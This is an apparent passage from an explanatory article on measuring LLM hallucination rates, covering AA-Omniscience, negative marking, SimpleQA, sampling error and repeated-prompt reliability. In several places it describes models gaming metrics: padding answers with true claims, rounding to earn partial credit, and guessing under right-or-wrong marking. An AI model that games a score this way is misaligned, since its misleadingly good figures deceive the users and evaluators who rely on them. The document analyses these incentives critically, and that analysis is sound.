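The last row assumes five claims in every attempted answer and one false claim in every wrong answer. A journalist could correctly report Model A's hallucination rate as either 7% or 75%. K-QA's best result can likewise be reported as 15 contradictions per 100 answers or as 2% of reference statements contradicted.

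Dividing false answers by all questions gives how often a user receives a false answer. Dividing by attempted questions is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have. Dividing by questions not answered correctly gives how often a model makes something up instead of admitting it doesn't have the right answer. Counting claims makes sense for long answers, but a model can lower that rate by padding. If Model A added five safe, true claims to each answer, its rate would fall from 7% to 3% while users still received 30 false answers.

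Model B has the lower rate in every row, but it also gives half as many right answers, which none of these rates shows.

### AA-Omniscience

In a widely quoted test, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering.

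An automated agent, rather than experts, wrote the questions and reference answers. It took facts from authoritative sources and turned them into questions with one short, exact answer, and people only reviewed and validated them. The agent also revised or removed ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It then tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. This is far cheaper than paying a physician for two hours per answer, but an agent can misread a good source, as the faulty drafts in the textbook study showed.

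The models receive no documents or tools. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then puts each answer into one of four categories. When the reference value for the energy content of a type of coal coke is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four categories, then

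accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Model A scores 30 on the index and Model B scores 20, so A ranks higher even though its hallucination rate is 75% and B's is 14%.

Correct answers don't enter the hallucination rate, so a model that answered 99 questions correctly and one wrongly would have a rate of 100%. If Model A attempted the 10 questions it had skipped and got 9 of them right, its rate would rise from 75% to 100%. Partially correct answers count only in the denominator, so a model can lower its rate by rounding a figure when it is unsure of the decimal. A model that abstained on everything would have a perfect rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would also score 0 on the index, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The most cautious of those models still attempted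 42% of the questions.

The first results show how much the choice of denominator affects the hallucination rates of real models. The table takes accuracy and hallucination rates from the paper and from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The other columns are calculated from these, and the fourth column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Wrong, of right and wrong answers (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
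|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 58 | 26 | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 46 | 48 | 5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 39 | 49 | 56 | 81 | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested, yet it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Its answers were also less reliable than those of Claude 4.1 Opus, whose hallucination rate was nearly twice as high.

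### What 4.2% means for Gemini 4 Carbon

Artificial Analysis has since halved the test to 3,000 questions. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, along with the 600 that the company had published. The company also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower as a result, so scores from the two versions can't be compared.

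On the benchmark's own page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads in both accuracy (79%) and the index (67), now called the Net Score. Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning and Gemini 4 Argon at high reasoning are both at 4%, followed at 8% by LFM3-1.7B, which is presumably too small to answer many of the questions correctly.

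The 4% for Carbon matches, after rounding, the 4.2% in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Voss writes that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but the figure is the share of false answers among the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly. Voss also reports that this was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. That leaves at most 55% that Carbon did not answer correctly, and 4.2% of 55% is 2.3%. Carbon therefore gave false answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions, which is less often than Voss's wording suggests.

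Claude Fable 5.2 gave far more right answers than Carbon, and far more wrong ones. Its accuracy minus its Net Score is 12%, the share of questions it got wrong. Dividing that by the 21% it didn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, roughly 14 times Carbon's. As a share of all questions, Fable's wrong answers were at least five times as common as Carbon's. A reader might well prefer Fable if they can check its answers, but otherwise has reason to choose Carbon.

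The reasoning setting may also affect the rate. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Carbon's hallucination rate at launch was 11%, up from 4% for Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives launch results for high reasoning, whereas the current 4% is for medium. If the 11% comes from the same test, Carbon may have guessed more often after reasoning for longer.

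Using the wrong denominator can also make a model look much worse. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which by that definition would add up to 142% of the questions. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the index of 13 that the article reports.

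### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

As with the birthday question, guessing raises the expected score on any test that deducts nothing for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such marking abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Suppose two models correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. The second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, but the second also gives 36 false answers.

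Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a model grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They conclude that adding another hallucination test won't help much as long as developers care most about tests that reward guessing.

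They propose negative marking, which some exams already use, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Each question would come with a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

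Answering pays only if this is greater than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

p − pt > t − pt

p > t

The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to a penalty of 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 90% to a penalty of 9. Conventional marking has a threshold of 0.

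The choice of penalty can decide which model wins.

| Threshold | Penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 50% | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 75% | 3 | −30 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −210 | −60 |

The two models tie at a penalty of 1.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 60%. The table uses the same answers at every penalty, though a good model would abstain more as the penalty rose. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions. AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that interprets "confident" as 90% sure will lose points by abstaining too often.

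### Objections to the penalty

No single confidence threshold suits every use, because a wrong answer about a drug dose could kill someone while one in a pub quiz does no harm. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the application. They would settle for a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. Researchers can also test a model at several thresholds. If its error rate is the same at 50% and 90%, it is not adjusting to the instructions.

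Models may also misjudge their own confidence. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions on which it is "90% sure". At a threshold of 75%, it answers them all and loses an average of 0.6 points per question (0.6 − 0.4 × 3). The penalty arguably lowers the score for misjudged confidence as much as for ignorance, and both harm a user who relies on the model's confidence.

A harder problem is that the scheme was designed for short answers. Kalai and colleagues would count a biography with 30 true claims and one false birthday as an error, though they accept that degrees of error would be more natural. The scheme also has no separate mark for a partly uncertain reply such as "sometime in autumn", which is better than an invented date and more useful than "I don't know". For expert-written references, a separate penalty for each false statement would make more sense than one penalty for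 the whole answer.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing can still gain marks by guessing if wrong answers lose no marks. Some errors also aren't caused by missing information. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

It is still uncertain whether new marking would lead to better models. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives, not from an experiment in which developers trained models under different rules. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees with them about tests but adds that the rewards used in training can also favour long, confident answers over accurate ones, so developers might have to change those rewards as well. The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 26% to 4% in the year after it introduced its penalty.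 This fits the argument, but the models and the questions both changed, so the penalty may have contributed little to the fall.

Combining scores can also leave developers with no fixed threshold for when a model should abstain. Artificial Analysis' main index, for example, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Model A would contribute 7.25 points to the index (10 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.25). If it attempted its 10 skipped questions and got 9 right, its contribution would fall to 6.9, because its hallucination rate would reach 100%. But Model B would gain by attempting 10 of its skipped questions even if it got only 6 right.

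### SimpleQA and questions that earlier models failed

SimpleQA, OpenAI's quiz of obscure facts, has three marks: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its summary score, the F-score, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of attempted questions that it gets right:

F-score = 2 × right / (all questions + attempted questions)

Model A scores 120/190, or 63%, and Model B scores 60/140, or 43%. The formula gives some credit for abstaining, but an extra guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Model A therefore gains by guessing when it is more than about 32% sure, and Model B when it is more than about 21% sure. SimpleQA's designers also suggested subtracting points for wrong answers, and Jackson and colleagues based their index on that suggestion.

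How OpenAI chose the questions also affects what a score means, because it mainly kept questions that at least one of its earlier models had answered incorrectly. Suppose an older model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and researchers put only those 200 in the test. A newer model from the same company gets 100 of the original 1,000 wrong, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 because it has some of the same gaps as the older model.

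| | Error rate on all 1,000 (%) | Error rate on the 200 kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 100 |
| Newer model, same company | 10 | 30 |
| Equally good model, unrelated errors | 10 | 10 |

The test shows the error rate falling from 100% to 30%, when it actually fell from 20% to 10%. It also makes the newer model look three times as error-prone as an equally good one whose errors are unrelated to the older model's. Even the older model, unchanged, would probably get some questions right if it took the test again, since some of its original errors would have been due to chance.

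Selecting difficult questions is reasonable, because a test can't show which model is best if every model answers every question correctly. AA-Omniscience removed easy questions for the same reason. But a 40% error rate on SimpleQA would mean that a model is wrong about 40% of a set of unusually difficult facts, which would be weak evidence of how often it misleads its users.

### Sampling error

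Any test uses only some of the questions that researchers could have asked. If a model's measured error rate is r on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

For a rate of 15% on 201 questions, the number in K-QA, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/201), or 4.9 percentage points. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%. To measure a rate of 3% to within 1 point, researchers would need about 1,100 questions.

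The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A model with a true error rate of 1.5% has a 98.5% chance of getting each question right, so its chance of getting 200 in a row right is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. No errors in 200 questions is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a hospital that put 100,000 such questions to the model could receive about 1,500 false answers.

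Comparing two models on the same questions requires knowing which questions each one failed. Suppose that on 201 questions one model makes 30 errors and another makes 20. If they share 18 errors, the weaker model fails alone 12 times and the stronger one only twice, which would be unlikely if they were equally good. If they share only 5, they fail alone 25 and 15 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers should therefore publish the mark for every question as well as the totals.

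Even with 3,000 questions, AA-Omniscience can't always separate models whose hallucination rates are close. If Carbon got 45% right, its 4.2% hallucination rate is based on the 1,650 questions it didn't get right, and the margin of error is about 1 point either way. That is too wide to tell whether Carbon hallucinates less than Argon. Jackson and colleagues ran the full test ten times on a sample of models and found that the index hardly changed. This is good evidence that the models' answers are stable, but it doesn't reduce the margin of error, because each run used the same questions.

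Claims from the same answer are not independent evidence, since a model that has confused two drugs may get five claims in a row wrong. With 201 answers of eight claims each and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer, the 1,608 claims provide only about as much evidence as 670 independent ones.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

A model can also answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released by Google DeepMind on 24 November 2026, tests for this by having 18 models answer 544 easy prompts repeatedly. The prompts come in families of four closely related variants. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

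Asking each question several times can separate random errors from consistent ones. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will almost always get at least one of four tries right, but it will get all four right only 89% of the time. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, both figures are 97%. A test that asks each question once can't distinguish these two models.

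The best five models got 96–98% of single tries right and at least one answer right in every family. But on average, they answered every repeat and variant correctly in only 85.8% of families. Across all models, the difference between the percentage of families with at least one right answer and the percentage with all answers right ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable.

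Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 92.4% of families fully correct. Rojas concludes that the model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. This is another mistake about the denominator, because 7.6% is the share of families it failed, and a single wrong answer is enough to fail a family.

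The result shouldn't be read as a hallucination rate. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounting mugs in an image is quite different from inventing a study. The prompts were also selected for failure, since a family was included only if at least one of five earlier models got its original prompt wrong at least once in four tries. Only one of those five models was OpenAI's, which may have slightly helped OpenAI's newer models.

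Still, the same arithmetic applies to anyone who relies on a chatbot for many facts. If the error rate is 3% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false answer in 20 questions is 46%.

### From the test to real use

A precise rate may still be a poor guide to what users will experience, partly because test questions leak into training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and is wrong on 15% of the rest, its measured error rate is 10.5%, but its error rate on new questions would still be 15%.

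Researchers can look for leaks by publishing some questions and keeping others private. When version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience came out, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.991, and the models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions. The models could hardly have trained on questions that had just come out, so this mainly shows that the public set is a fair sample. A leak would appear later as a growing advantage on the public questions. The correlation alone might not reveal a leak, because it would stay high if every model had memorised the same answers. Kelly and colleagues have likewise published only about 20% of their prompts.

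Test questions also differ from the ones people ask. AA-Omniscience covers facts that only an expert would know, with short answers such as dates, names and numbers. If a model were wrong on 12% of questions like these and 1% of everyday ones, a user who asked one difficult question in ten would see an error rate of about 2%. A specialist who asked only difficult questions would see 12%. Long explanations also give a model more room to invent details than short answers do.

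A test's instructions can make a model look more careful than it is in practice. AA-Omniscience tells models to abstain when they are unsure, but few people add that instruction to their own questions. Without it, a model may guess more often, so its hallucination rate could be higher than the published one even on the same questions.

Access to search usually lowers the hallucination rate. AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall without tools, while many people use chatbots that search the web. In HalluHard, search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average failure rate. Artificial Analysis defends testing without search by arguing that a model needs some knowledge to search well. For instance, someone who asks about "MCP" probably means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, and a model without that knowledge may look up the wrong thing. That is a good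 reason to measure recall, but a hospital or law firm choosing a chatbot also needs the error rate with search on. It could collect a random sample of its staff's questions, have experts write the reference answers, and test the chatbot with the same instructions and tools that the staff will use.
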